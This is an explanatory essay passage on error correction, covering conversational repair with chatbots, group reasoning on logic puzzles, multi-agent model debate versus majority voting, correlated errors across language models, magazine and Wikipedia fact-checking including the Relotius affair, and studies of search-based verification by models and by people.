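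Morosini and colleagues tested Loci on games of Twenty Questions in which a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, played both the assistant and the user. After a wrong guess, Loci needed about 8 more interactions on average to reach the right answer, compared with about 20 for the best alternative and about 42 for starting again. Even when Loci checked every suspect interpretation with the user, it recovered with 41% fewer interactions than when Llama chose which ones to check. The researchers suggest that whatever caused the original misreading may also have distorted Llama's diagnosis. If so, a model reviewing its own conversation is especially prone to correlated errors. Loci has limited use for now because it needs a complete list of what the user might want and assumes that the user won't change their mind.

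### When people know they are talking to a machine

Repair also depends on people bothering to ask. Corti and Gillespie (2016), in *Co-constructing intersubjectivity with artificial conversational agents*, had 108 adults talk for ten minutes with Cleverbot, a chatbot that predates modern language models. Some read its replies on a screen, while others sat opposite a woman who repeated the replies as she heard them through a hidden earpiece. The researchers told about half of each group that a chatbot was producing the words.

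Corti reports in *Developing the cyranoid method* that the odds of a participant responding to a remark by requesting repair were 41% lower among those who knew about the chatbot. The odds were also 32% lower with a screen than with a human speaker. Participants often let nonsense pass, and one answered a baffling remark about a "celestial being" with "Fair enough." The groups did not differ significantly when Cleverbot asked participants to clarify something.

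Participants had good reason to give up on Cleverbot, which made a genuine attempt at repair after only 22% of their requests. They made one after 84% of its requests. People may question today's chatbots more often, since these can usually clarify their replies. But if people keep letting misunderstandings pass, they will miss errors that a model could have corrected.

Some exchanges that pass through AI assistants leave no obvious moment to ask what someone meant. Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, imagines a head of state whose AI assistant turns a vague request into a letter to a defence ministry. The ministry's assistant reads the letter as an order and summarises it for the minister, who takes the firm wording as a sign of urgency. The example doesn't show how common such failures are, but a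 single "Do you mean we should act now?" at any stage could have stopped the mistake.

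## Group discussion and voting, among people and among models

Explaining why an answer is wrong helps more than asking "Are you sure?", which leaves the other person to find the mistake. A larger group is more likely to include someone who can explain it. Psychologists have measured how much this helps by giving groups puzzles with a provably right answer.

### The four-card puzzle

The best-known of these is the selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1966. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Participants must say which cards they need to turn over to find out whether all four obey the rule.

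Only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. The E could have an odd number on the back, and the 7 could have a vowel, so the answer is E and 7. The K is irrelevant because the rule covers only vowels, and the 4 is irrelevant because the rule allows any letter behind an even number. Many people choose the 4 instead of the 7, perhaps because they look for cards that fit the rule rather than cards that could break it.

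About 10% of people solve the task alone. In 1998, David Moshman and Molly Geil gave it to 143 undergraduates. 32 worked alone, and the rest worked in 20 groups of five or six. Sperber reports in *Reasoning as a social competence* that 9% of the individuals solved it, compared with 70% of the groups that worked together from the start and 80% of the groups whose members had first tried it alone. The group percentages are rough because there were only ten groups of each kind. Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso (2024), in *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning*, cite two later experiments with smaller but still large improvements, from 9% to 50% and from 20% to 63%.

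The groups did better than they would have by adopting the answer of any member who had solved the puzzle alone. If each person has a 9% chance of solving it, a group of five or six has only about a 40% chance of including a solver. Some groups succeeded even though every member had failed alone. One member may see why the 4 is useless and another why the 7 matters, so they can reach the answer by combining what they noticed.

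Mercier, Trouche and colleagues (2015), in *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning*, asked people in several countries to estimate how well individuals and groups would do on the task. Every sample, including psychologists who study reasoning and European managers, underestimated the benefit of discussion.

The selection task is much better evidence than Diamond's memory study for the strong claim that most human accuracy comes from other people's checking. Only 5–7% of the details in Diamond's study were wrong, whereas about 90% of people fail the selection task when working alone, and most of the success comes from working with others.

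### Argument or confidence?

*Why do humans reason?* (Mercier and Sperber, 2011) argues that reasoning evolved mainly to help people produce and judge arguments. People depend on what others tell them, which exposes them to mistakes and lies. A listener who rejected every surprising claim would miss the true ones. A speaker can overcome this distrust by showing that the claim follows from something the listener already believes.

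If this is right, people should mostly look for arguments that support their own side, a tendency psychologists call confirmation bias. It does the most harm when someone reasons alone, because nobody supplies the opposing arguments. When members of a group disagree, each side finds the weaknesses in the other's case. But if they all agree from the start, they give one another more reasons for the shared view without testing them, so they usually come to hold it more firmly.

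The groups' success has simpler possible explanations, such as that members copy whoever seems cleverest or try harder in company. Mercier and Sperber reply to the first that, in transcripts of these discussions, most people change their minds only once an argument has convinced them. They reply to the second that groups often put in less effort than individuals, and that paying people seldom improves their reasoning. They also accept that skill in argument is compatible with other accounts of why reasoning evolved, but the case for group discussion doesn't depend on their evolutionary theory.

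A third possibility is that the group adopts the most confident person's answer. Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) tested this in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* by removing the speaker. In the puzzle they used, Paul, who is married, looks at Linda, and Linda looks at Patrick, who is unmarried. Participants had to say whether a married person is looking at an unmarried person. The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at unmarried Patrick, and if she isn't, married Paul is looking at her. Most people answer that they can't tell without knowing whether Linda is married.

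Participants answered a puzzle online and then read one short argument for the opposite answer, written by an anonymous earlier participant. Of the 166 people who had given the usual wrong answer, 39% switched to the right one, and nearly all who switched could then explain it. None of the 19 who had been right switched. People who had been less sure of their wrong answer were no more likely to give it up. In a follow-up, the researchers changed the puzzle so that the same argument no longer worked, and only one of 26 people who had answered correctly changed their mind.

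Trouche and colleagues then had students discuss the puzzle face to face. In the 22 groups they analysed, 22% of the students were right before the discussion and 63% afterwards. All 11 groups that included a solver, meaning a student who had the right answer beforehand, adopted that answer, even though the solver faced a unanimous majority in five of them and the most confident member had been wrong in four. Three other groups found the answer during the discussion. The researchers excluded one further group, which had a solver but rejected the usual answer, because its members had argued that a widowed person might count as neither married nor unmarried.

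When the students later worked alone on two similar puzzles, 39% solved both. Many had therefore learned how to solve such puzzles, but some of the 63% had probably accepted their group's answer without fully understanding it.

### When discussion doesn't help people

These puzzles suit discussion unusually well. For discussion to work, one member has to find the right answer, or the group has to assemble it from partial insights, and someone then has to demonstrate it in a way the others can follow. A person who guessed correctly, or who remembers a date correctly but has no record of it, can't do that.

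People can adopt a more confident partner's wrong answer even when the right answer is provable. Trouche and colleagues cite a 1997 experiment in which pairs solved easy mathematical problems. All 24 pairs whose more confident partner was right adopted that partner's answer, but so did 7 of the 12 pairs whose more confident partner was wrong. Another experiment they cite found that the only person in a group to solve a problem may not speak up if they lack confidence.

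Groups also struggle when a wrong answer seems natural to everyone. Massolo and colleagues asked 239 Argentine students whether the conclusions of short arguments followed logically. In one argument, the premises are that no writer is an actress and that some famous women are actresses, and the conclusion is that some writers are not famous women. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, because the premises allow every writer to be a famous woman who doesn't act.

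Groups judged 81% of the valid arguments correctly, compared with 68% for individuals. On invalid arguments with believable conclusions, groups did worse, judging about 50% correctly compared with 61% for individuals. To reject such an argument, someone has to imagine a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion false. People who all believe the conclusion already have little reason to look for such a situation.

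In a 2025 encyclopedia entry, *Reasoning and Argumentation*, Mercier concludes that discussion helps when people want the same outcome but disagree about something. Citing a 2023 paper by Yilun Du and colleagues, Mercier adds that discussions between chatbots seem to bring similar benefits. Later experiments make the benefits for chatbots much less certain.

### Models that read one another's answers

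In Du's method, several language models, often copies of the same one, answer a question separately and give their reasoning. Software then shows each model the other answers and prompts it to update its own, using them as advice. After two or more rounds, the software takes the most common answer. Researchers call this multi-agent debate, although it has no judge, unlike debates in which two AI systems try to convince a weaker one acting as judge.

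The method combines discussion with voting, so a good result could come from either. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separated their effects by also counting the votes before any discussion. Five copies of a model answered seven sets of questions, on subjects including arithmetic, medicine and common sense, and discussed them for two, three or five rounds.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, average correct | Llama 3.1 8B, average correct |
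|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Discussion, each copy reads all the others | 70.5–73.8% | 67.6–69.3% |
| Discussion, each copy reads only some of the others | 71.6–73.3% | 67.5–69.9% |
| Discussion, one copy combines the answers | 65.5–66.7% | 56.7–60.9% |

On average, voting without discussion beat every form of discussion for both models. For Qwen, six of the nine versions of discussion did worse than one copy alone, although Choi and colleagues write that discussion consistently beats a single model. Discussion did best when the researchers gave the copies different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, for medical questions, reaching about 84% compared with 82% for voting.

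Voting helped Qwen most where its errors were probably random slips. It raised accuracy from 81% to 99% on arithmetic and from 87% to 94% on school mathematics, but added only about 1 percentage point on medical and common-sense questions. If a model miscalculates in a different way each time, the wrong answers split the vote and the right one wins, but if it has learned something false, most copies will repeat it. Llama gained 8 to 10 points on the medical and common-sense questions, perhaps because its answers varied more between attempts.

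Voting pools answers, much as psychologists pool the memories of people who have never met. It is not social verification, because nobody tests anyone else's claim. Much of the improvement that researchers had credited to models correcting one another therefore seems to come from asking the same question several times.

### Why discussion may leave accuracy unchanged

Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. Imagine that each model draws its answer from an urn with three balls marked with the right answer and two marked with a wrong one, so it has a 0.6 chance of being right. After a model receives another model's answer, it adds a ball marked with that answer to its urn.

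Suppose the other model has an identical urn. With probability 0.6, the first model hears the right answer, and its chance of being right rises to 4/6. With probability 0.4, it hears the wrong answer, and its chance falls to 3/6. On average, its new chance of being right is

0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6,

which is where it started. Mathematicians call a quantity a martingale if its expected next value always equals its current value. Any single discussion can move a model towards the truth or away from it, but the two effects cancel out on average. In the experiments, the average accuracy of the individual copies did stay almost flat from round to round.

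This proof assumes that models count answers and ignore the reasons behind them. People in Trouche's online experiment did respond to reasons. Good arguments persuaded 39% of those who were wrong to change their answers, and bad arguments persuaded none of those who were right, so reading the arguments could only raise accuracy. Choi and colleagues created a similar imbalance by preventing any copy that had reached the right answer from changing it, which raised Qwen's average to 82–84%. This rule can't be used in practice because it requires knowing the answers in advance, but it shows how much accuracy the copies lost by abandoning right answers.

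Models that discuss questions often give up right answers to agree with each other. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) put GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B into ten different groups of three and compared their votes before and after two rounds of discussion. On common-sense questions, accuracy fell in all ten groups, by 0.8 to 8 percentage points. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, accuracy fell in seven groups, and the worst group dropped from 40% to 28%. On school mathematics, accuracy rose in six groups and fell in four. Each test used samples of 100 questions, so the smallest changes may be chance.

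The better results in mathematics fit the human pattern, since a model can demonstrate a calculation more easily than a common-sense judgement. But arithmetic was also the task on which discussion lowered Qwen's score the most compared with voting. When every copy read all the others, its score fell from 76% after two rounds to 67% after three. Being able to prove an answer helps only if the other copies can recognise the proof. These were all small or older models, and stronger ones may judge arguments better.

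### Condorcet's theorem and shared mistakes

The French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet explained in 1785 why a vote can be more reliable than the people who cast it. Suppose a question has two possible answers, each voter has the same chance *p* of being right, and the voters err independently. If *p* is above one half, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If *p* is below one half, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

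Take five voters who are each right 60% of the time. The majority is right when three, four or five of them are right, which has a probability of

10(0.6)³(0.4)² + 5(0.6)⁴(0.4) + (0.6)⁵ ≈ 0.35 + 0.26 + 0.08 ≈ 0.68.

Five voters therefore raise accuracy from 60% to 68%. With 25 voters it would be about 85%, and with 101 about 98%.

Correlated errors can cancel the gain from voting. If the five voters always make the same mistakes, the vote is right 60% of the time, the same as any one of them. The vote can even be less accurate than a single voter. Suppose each voter is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 30% on the other half, which still averages 60%. The majority is right on 99% of the easy questions but only 16% of the hard ones, or about 58% overall. Adding more voters would lower this towards 50%, because the majority of a large group is almost always right on the easy questions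 and almost always wrong on the hard ones.

When a question has more than two possible answers, the accuracy of a vote also depends on whether voters who are wrong choose the same wrong answer. For example, if five voters are each right 40% of the time on questions with four options, and their errors spread evenly over the other three, the most common answer is right about 51% of the time, with ties settled at random. That falls to 32% if all their errors fall on one tempting option.

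When language models answer a question incorrectly, they tend to choose the same wrong answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. Among 349 models tested on harder questions with up to ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

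Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions, since a tempting option or a mistake in the answer key would also draw people to the same wrong answer. Kim and colleagues did not compare the models with people. Whatever the cause, a second model will miss many of the first one's errors. When the researchers used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their answers correct whenever it shared their mistakes. AI reviewers of scientific papers could also miss the same errors as one another, even when their reviews are pooled.

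A majority vote can also be less accurate than its best voter. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions without internet access, and the models' accuracy ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%. An equal vote among them would give the weakest model as much influence as the strongest. Suppose three voters err independently on questions with two possible answers, and one is right 90% of the time while the other two are right 60% of the time. The majority is right only about 79% of the time, so anyone who knows which voter is best would do better to follow that voter.

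Models also share errors when they forecast events. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. It cites earlier research, on different questions, that found typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

A formula in *Hear Both Sides* by Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) makes the difference easier to picture. If *N* equally good forecasters have errors with an average correlation of *ρ*, averaging their forecasts is as useful as averaging

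*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. This assumes that their errors have no shared tendency to run too high or too low. At the models' average correlation of 0.77, three models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Three people with correlations between 0.1 and 0.3 are worth about 1.9 to 2.5. Adding more models would barely help, because at a correlation of 0.77 even an unlimited number is worth only 1.3.

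### Protecting the minority answer

Discussion among models can make this problem worse. Once five copies of a model have read one another's answers, their votes are no longer independent, and a correct answer that only a minority gave at first may disappear before the final vote. Two designs from 2026 try to prevent this.

Nguyen and colleagues reduce repetition by using another model to read all the answers after each round and pick out those that disagree most with one another and with the majority. The software passes on only these answers, with their wording unchanged. If two copies answer A and one answers B, the copies that chose A receive the argument for B instead of another argument for A. The software also gives the copies the leading answer and how certain each copy was of its own answer.

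Averaged across six sets of questions, this method beat voting by 1 to 6 percentage points for each of four small models, and it also beat ordinary discussion for all four. For the smallest model, ordinary discussion did better than voting, 52.9% against 49.9%.

*Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the discussion unchanged but changes how the votes are counted. Three models from different companies discussed 1,754 questions, and 686 discussions ended in a two-to-one split. The lone model was right in 175 of those splits, or about a quarter. Majority voting got 74.3% of all the questions right, and a rule that sided with the minority only when it was right would have raised this to 84.3%.

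He and colleagues trained a small statistical program to pick out the splits in which the minority was probably right, because always siding with the minority would do far more harm than good. The program uses 22 features of each discussion, such as whether the lone model kept its position and whether it introduced new arguments. When the program overturned a vote, it was right 81% of the time, and it improved accuracy on all six sets of questions. The researchers used a separate threshold for each set, so the gains may be smaller on unfamiliar kinds of questions.

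They also asked a language model to read the discussions and decide which side was right. It chose more of the correct minority answers than the statistical program did, but overturned so many correct majorities that overall accuracy fell. He and colleagues attribute this to blind spots that the judge shared with the models it was judging. Their statistical program also carries some of that risk, because eight of its 22 features come from GPT-4o's assessment of the arguments.

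## Fact-checking a draft with outside sources

People or models in a discussion can use only what they already know or can work out. If they all misremember someone's birth date, more discussion won't correct it, but a birth certificate will. Fact-checkers compare a draft with evidence that exists independently of its writer.

### How a magazine's checking desk works

The German news weekly Der Spiegel runs one of the largest fact-checking desks in journalism. It had about 70 checkers in 2010, according to *Inside the World's Largest Fact Checking Operation*, an article by two of the magazine's staff in Columbia Journalism Review. The checkers specialised by subject, and the one for medical stories had been a doctor. Hauke Janssen, who headed the department, describes its procedure in *Organizing the newsroom for better and accurate investigative reporting*.

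Once editors have finished with an article, a checker underlines every factual claim and marks each one as correct, incorrect or unverifiable. The checker starts with the author's research material, then looks for other sources that are independent of one another and, if possible, more accurate. Checkers prefer original documents, so they read the full study instead of the press release about it. They write each correction in the margin with its source.

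The checker then discusses any contradictions and unverifiable facts with the author. This helps prevent mistaken corrections, because the author often knows more about the story, but it also lets the author reject valid ones. Checkers record the rejected corrections and check the article again after the author revises it. When time is short, they focus on dates, names, job titles, quotations and contradictions within the text.

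The fact-checkers also help authors with research earlier in the week, which might make them too trusting of sources they found themselves. Axel Pult, then the department's deputy head, told the Columbia Journalism Review that this was fine as long as nobody checked their own writing. He described the checking stage as "more of an adversarial relationship".

Janssen cites a 2008 University of Hamburg thesis for a count of every correction the desk made to one issue. The total was 1,153, including 449 mistakes and 400 imprecise passages that authors and editors had missed. Calculating an error rate would also require the number of claims in the issue. For example, 449 mistakes would be about 4.5% of 10,000 claims but about 9% of 5,000. The desk's detection rate is also unknown, because nobody counted the mistakes it missed.

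### The Relotius affair

In December 2018, Der Spiegel announced that its prize-winning reporter Claas Relotius had been inventing stories for years. The magazine set up a three-person commission to investigate. One member, Brigitte Fehrle, writes in *The Relotius Scandal* that almost all of Relotius's articles proved incorrect or entirely false.

Relotius wrote reportage, often from war zones, prisons and small American towns, and much of it described scenes no other journalist had witnessed. A checker can look up a town's population but not what somebody said in a kitchen there. Under the rules Janssen describes, checkers needed the author's permission to contact a person featured in an article, although they often did speak to sources. They also began with the author's research material, so an author could forge the evidence for his own draft. According to Fehrle, Relotius deceived colleagues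 with invented people, places and documents.

Lucas Graves of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism said in a report carried by the Bangor Daily News (2018) that such checking may find inaccuracies but isn't designed to catch deliberate fabrication. That explains only part of the failure. According to The German Times, the desk also missed errors in the distances, the descriptions of the landscape and the share of Trump voters in an article about Fergus Falls, Minnesota. A map and the election results would have exposed some of these. According to the German blog post *Fakten versus literarische Qualität* (2019), the commission listed the desk's failure to find such errors among the causes, along with the pressure of journalism prizes and the magazine's way of dealing with mistakes.

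Fehrle adds that colleagues trusted Relotius too much and that the reporters' department tended to mistake checking for mistrust. If so, the desk was probably least likely to catch errors in the work of writers everyone admired.

Another reporter, Juan Moreno, exposed the fraud. The magazine had assigned the two men to a joint story about the US–Mexico border, and Moreno, who doubted Relotius's part of it, looked up the people and places himself. The editors still took weeks to believe him, because they suspected that Moreno, a freelancer, envied Relotius, who was a star. Der Spiegel has since required reporters to document their research more fully, and set up an ombudsman's office to follow up doubts about its articles.

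### Open editing at Wikipedia

Most checking at Wikipedia happens after publication, and almost anyone can take part. The best-known test of its accuracy is *Internet encyclopaedias go head to head* (2005), by the journalist Jim Giles. *Nature* sent experts pairs of science articles from Wikipedia and Encyclopaedia Britannica without telling them which was which. In 42 pairs, the experts found 162 errors, omissions or misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, or about four and three per article. Each encyclopedia had four serious errors. Britannica disputed the method and many of the findings, and the comparison is more than 20 years old. It is still good evidence that volunteers can come fairly close to the accuracy of a professionally edited encyclopedia, at least in science.

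Wikipedia editors correct an error faster when it is easy to see. Fernanda Viégas, Martin Wattenberg and Kushal Dave found in 2004 that when someone deleted most of a page, editors typically restored it within three minutes. For *Early Response to False Claims in Wikipedia* (2008), the philosopher P. D. Magnus planted 36 plausible falsehoods about philosophers. Editors removed between a third and a half of them within 48 hours. A false detail in a biography is harder to notice than a blank page because the reader has to know the subject or look it up.

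Software already does some of this checking. In *When the Levee Breaks* (2013), Stuart Geiger and Aaron Halfaker studied periods when ClueBot NG, a program that automatically reverses vandalism on Wikipedia, had stopped running. Bad edits stayed up almost twice as long, but human editors eventually reversed them.

### Checking one sentence with a model

Der Spiegel publishes too many articles each day for its fact-checking desk to check them all. The Online News Association's *Enhancing Fact-Checking with AI at Der Spiegel* describes a prototype in which language models extract the factual statements from an article, look for evidence on the web and give each statement a confidence score. Human checkers then investigate the statements with low scores.

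A draft might include this sentence about a Portuguese footballer: "Bernardo Silva, who married Inês Tomaz in July 2023, plays for Manchester City." An automated check has four steps.

1. **Split.** The model turns the sentence into separate claims: "Bernardo Silva married Inês Tomaz in July 2023" and "Bernardo Silva plays for Manchester City". Each claim repeats the name so that it makes sense on its own.
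2. **Search.** The software searches for each claim and opens the most relevant pages.
3. **Compare.** The model decides whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or leaves it open. Sources confirm the wedding. For the club, older pages name Manchester City and recent ones name Real Madrid, so the model has to compare their dates.
4. **Revise.** The model changes only the part that is wrong: "Bernardo Silva, who married Inês Tomaz in July 2023, plays for Real Madrid."

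Splitting a draft into separate claims can introduce errors. If the draft was about the 2023 season, Manchester City was correct, but checking the claim without that context will produce a false alarm.

Researchers developed these steps between 2022 and 2024. RARR (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) searched for evidence about a model's answer and edited the parts that the evidence contradicted. FActScore (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) split biographies into single facts and calculated the share that Wikipedia supported, which was 58% for ChatGPT at the time. SAFE (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2024) used Google searches instead of Wikipedia. It agreed with human annotators on 72% of about 16,000 facts, and the researchers judged SAFE correct in 76 of the 100 disagreements they examined. Ordinary AI assistants can now search and compare sources while they write an answer.

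### Self-correction without a source

A simpler method is to have the model check its own answer without outside sources. Huang, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) by asking models to look for problems in their answers and then answer again. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89% after two. Some earlier studies had reported improvements, but they had used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising.

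A model rereads its answer with the same parameters that produced it, so if it learned the wrong birth date in training, it will probably consider that date correct again. Asking a model to find problems also implies that there are some, and most of GPT-4's first answers had none. CRITIC (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) let models consult a search engine or run a program before revising. The models' answers improved, and most of the improvement depended on the tools.

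Some newer models are much better at keeping their correct answers but still miss most of their mistakes, as Lachenmaier and colleagues found with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2026. Developers now train models to re-examine their reasoning before they answer. This helps most when a model can redo a calculation or test a program, and less with facts it never learned. In an early trial by Saeed and Razniewski, extra reasoning made GPT-5-mini's encyclopedia articles slightly less accurate.

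### How much search adds

To measure what a source adds, researchers have to test the same claims with and without search. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) did this with facts that had changed after the models' training, such as a player's club, a company's revenue or the warnings on a drug label. The main set had 225 such facts. Models judged claims that gave either the current value or the outdated one, first from memory and then with ten search results. Every model got the same search results, which always included a page with the answer.

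The models also had to find the one outdated line planted in a short list of facts about a person or a drug.

| Model | Claims judged correctly from memory | Claims judged correctly with search | Outdated lines found with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 54% | 94% | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55% | 90% | 95% |
| Gemma 4 31B, with reasoning | 48% | 78% | 96% |
| Gemma 4 31B, without reasoning | 46% | 77% | 87% |
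| gpt-oss-120b | 51% | 93% | 83% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 52% | 92% | 78% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58% | 85% | 67% |

Search raised accuracy on the claims by 27 to 42 percentage points. Without it, the models did about as well as chance, which was 50% because the claims came in pairs of one true and one false. The percentages leave out claims that a model declined to judge, so they understate the benefit. From memory, gpt-oss-120b judged 251 claims and got 128 right. With search, it judged 423 and got 394 right.

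Walters and colleagues chose facts that the models couldn't have learned, so the gain would be smaller for well-known facts that haven't changed. The fixed search results also always included a useful page, which made the task easier. This probably wasn't essential, because Luna did even better with its own live search, judging 97.5% of claims correctly.

The wording of the request strongly affected whether models flagged the outdated line. When asked only to add sources to the list of facts, not to check its accuracy, gpt-oss-120b left the line unflagged in 66% of lists and Luna in 12%. A model that can detect an error may still fail to flag it when asked to do something else.

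*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 76% on one set of questions from memory and 84% on another set with search. The difference between these scores doesn't measure how much search helps, because the two tests used different questions. The scores do suggest that a model with a poor memory can still be fairly good at searching. Across 15 models, memory scores ranged from 16% to 76%, while search scores ranged only from 60% to 84%. GPT-5 mini scored 16% from memory and 68% with search.

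### Why models still give outdated answers

In August 2026, Walters and colleagues asked Luna whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Luna ran one search and answered yes without opening any of the 18 results. The answer was wrong, because Enrique Lores had taken over the job on 1 March.

When Luna used its own live search, it opened no page in 54% of cases and relied on snippets, the few lines of text under each search result. Snippets often contain both old and new information. In the sports questions, they included the current club for 72% of the players and the former club for 70%. Across all seven model configurations, 6.4% of answers were outdated when the model opened no page, compared with 1.3% when it cited a page it had opened.

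The models differed in capability as well as in how often they opened pages, so those percentages don't prove that opening a page prevents errors. In a second experiment, which gives better evidence, Walters and colleagues put the relevant Wikipedia page into the prompt for 50 outdated sports claims. Gemma, run without reasoning, had accepted 14 of the 50 when it had to search for itself, and accepted none when the page was in its prompt. gpt-oss-20b went from accepting 11 of 47 to 1 of 50. Qwen improved less, from 16 of 49 to 8 of 49, so it sometimes repeated the outdated claim even with the correct information in its prompt.

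To investigate such cases, the researchers looked inside three of the smaller models. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and researchers can estimate which answer ranks highest at each layer. The prompts contained a statement naming a player's old club and a web page naming the new one. When Qwen answered wrongly, the new club ranked higher at first in the upper layers, but the old club overtook it in the last few. The page had strengthened the right answer without weakening the wrong one enough. These results show how the failure unfolds but not what causes it, because the researchers did not alter the layers to see whether the answer changed.

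When the software reminded the models of the full question after each page they opened, they passed 41 of 157 fact-list checks they had previously failed.

The models also tended to miss the same outdated lines, which makes a second model less useful as a checker. Models in the controlled test missed an outdated line 44% of the time if Luna had missed it using live search, but only 14% of the time if Luna had found it.

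### Finding an answer or confirming a guess

A model can also do well on a search test because it can guess the answer before searching and uses the web to confirm it. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examined this with BrowseComp, a widely used set of questions that usually take many searches to answer. Without tools, each of six models answered 20% to 45% of the questions correctly at least once in four attempts.

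The researchers then gave the models a search tool but removed every document that supported the right answer. Average success over four attempts fell from 26% without search to 6%. Some of the remaining documents looked relevant but were misleading, and these seem to have drawn models away from answers they would otherwise have given. The score may exaggerate the harm, since a model that found no evidence and sensibly declined to guess would also lose points. The models often ignored good evidence too. After retrieving a document that supported the answer, they used it within the next three steps less than a third of the time.

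To test how well models search without help from memory, the researchers wrote 335 new questions that depended on obscure facts from the previous 90 days. Without search, all 11 models scored below 2%. With search, they scored between 28% and 43%, compared with 51% to 77% on the older BrowseComp questions. Part of their apparent search skill on BrowseComp was therefore prior knowledge.

People who searched the web for answers to the same kinds of questions solved 31% of the new questions and 30% of the old ones. They had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up. Eight of the 11 models scored above 31% on the new set. The comparison slightly favours the models, because the researchers discarded any question that one of three human testers solved within half an hour. Even so, these models seem to search about as well as a patient person who isn't an expert.

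### When a source contains impossible numbers

Checking a draft against a source also requires checking the source, which may be wrong. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested whether models notice when a source is wrong. They wrote workplace message threads in which four sources disagreed about a figure, such as the share of customers a company keeps. They varied the evidence one source gave for its figure, from no evidence to a plausible study with either valid or impossible statistics. They also varied how many of the other three sources agreed with it.

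In one thread, an analyst put the share at 49%, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.97% to 49.03%. Such an interval shows how far an estimate might be off because of chance in the sample. The standard formula for its half-width, with a share *p* and a sample of *n* people, is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

A sample of 2,400 gives a margin of error of about 2 percentage points, so the interval should run from roughly 47% to 51%. That is more than 60 times as wide as the analyst's interval.

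All six models identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time when they reviewed a claim of this kind by itself. They were less reliable with other statistics. The best model identified an impossible value in a marketing study 23% of the time, and two models never did. All six also criticised every valid claim they reviewed, so a human editor would have learned little from the fact that a model objected.

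In the four-source threads, the models mostly stopped objecting. When no other source agreed with the tested source, adding impossible statistics to a plausible description of its study increased that source's influence on the models' estimates about 74% as much as adding valid statistics did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 noted in its reasoning that the interval looked suspicious but still gave the analyst's figure significant weight. Models may treat precise numbers as a sign of careful work, as people sometimes do.

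Pradhan and Goley then told the models to verify the statistics, and in one version listed the exact checks to make. They conclude that this produced general scepticism, because models that relied less on the impossible statistics also relied less on the valid ones. Their figures are somewhat more encouraging for two of the models. They measured a source's influence on a scale from 0 (the model followed the other sources) to 1 (it followed this one). With the general instruction to verify, Claude Opus 4.5's score fell by 0.24 for impossible statistics and 0.05 for valid ones. With the list of checks, GPT-5.4's score fell by 0.22 and 0.04 respectively. These differences are useful, but an editor who already knew which checks to list would have little need for the model to find the problem.

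### People checking an AI's answer

A person with a search engine might guard against these failures. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each on surgery, contract law, evidence law and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants first estimated the probability that each answer was right. They then read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, revised their estimates, researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using AI, and gave a final estimate.

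GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, and the researchers told participants that it was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time". Half of the participants also received a list of research questions, written by GPT-4, to help them check its answer. That group got 73% of the answers right and the other group got 74%, so both did slightly worse than if they had accepted GPT-4's answer every time. Participants must have corrected some of its mistakes, but they rejected at least as many of its right answers.

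For the problems GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of the research questions it suggested were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

After researching online, participants on average became more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias.

Some increase in confidence would be reasonable even for an unbiased checker. Suppose research exposes 30% of wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one. An answer that started with a 75% chance of being right and survived the research would then have a chance of

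0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.7) ≈ 0.81.

The checker can't tell which of the remaining answers are wrong, so confidence in all of them should rise. But a checker this good would also raise overall accuracy from 75% to about 82%. The participants were no more accurate than GPT-4, so their research gave them little reason to be more confident.

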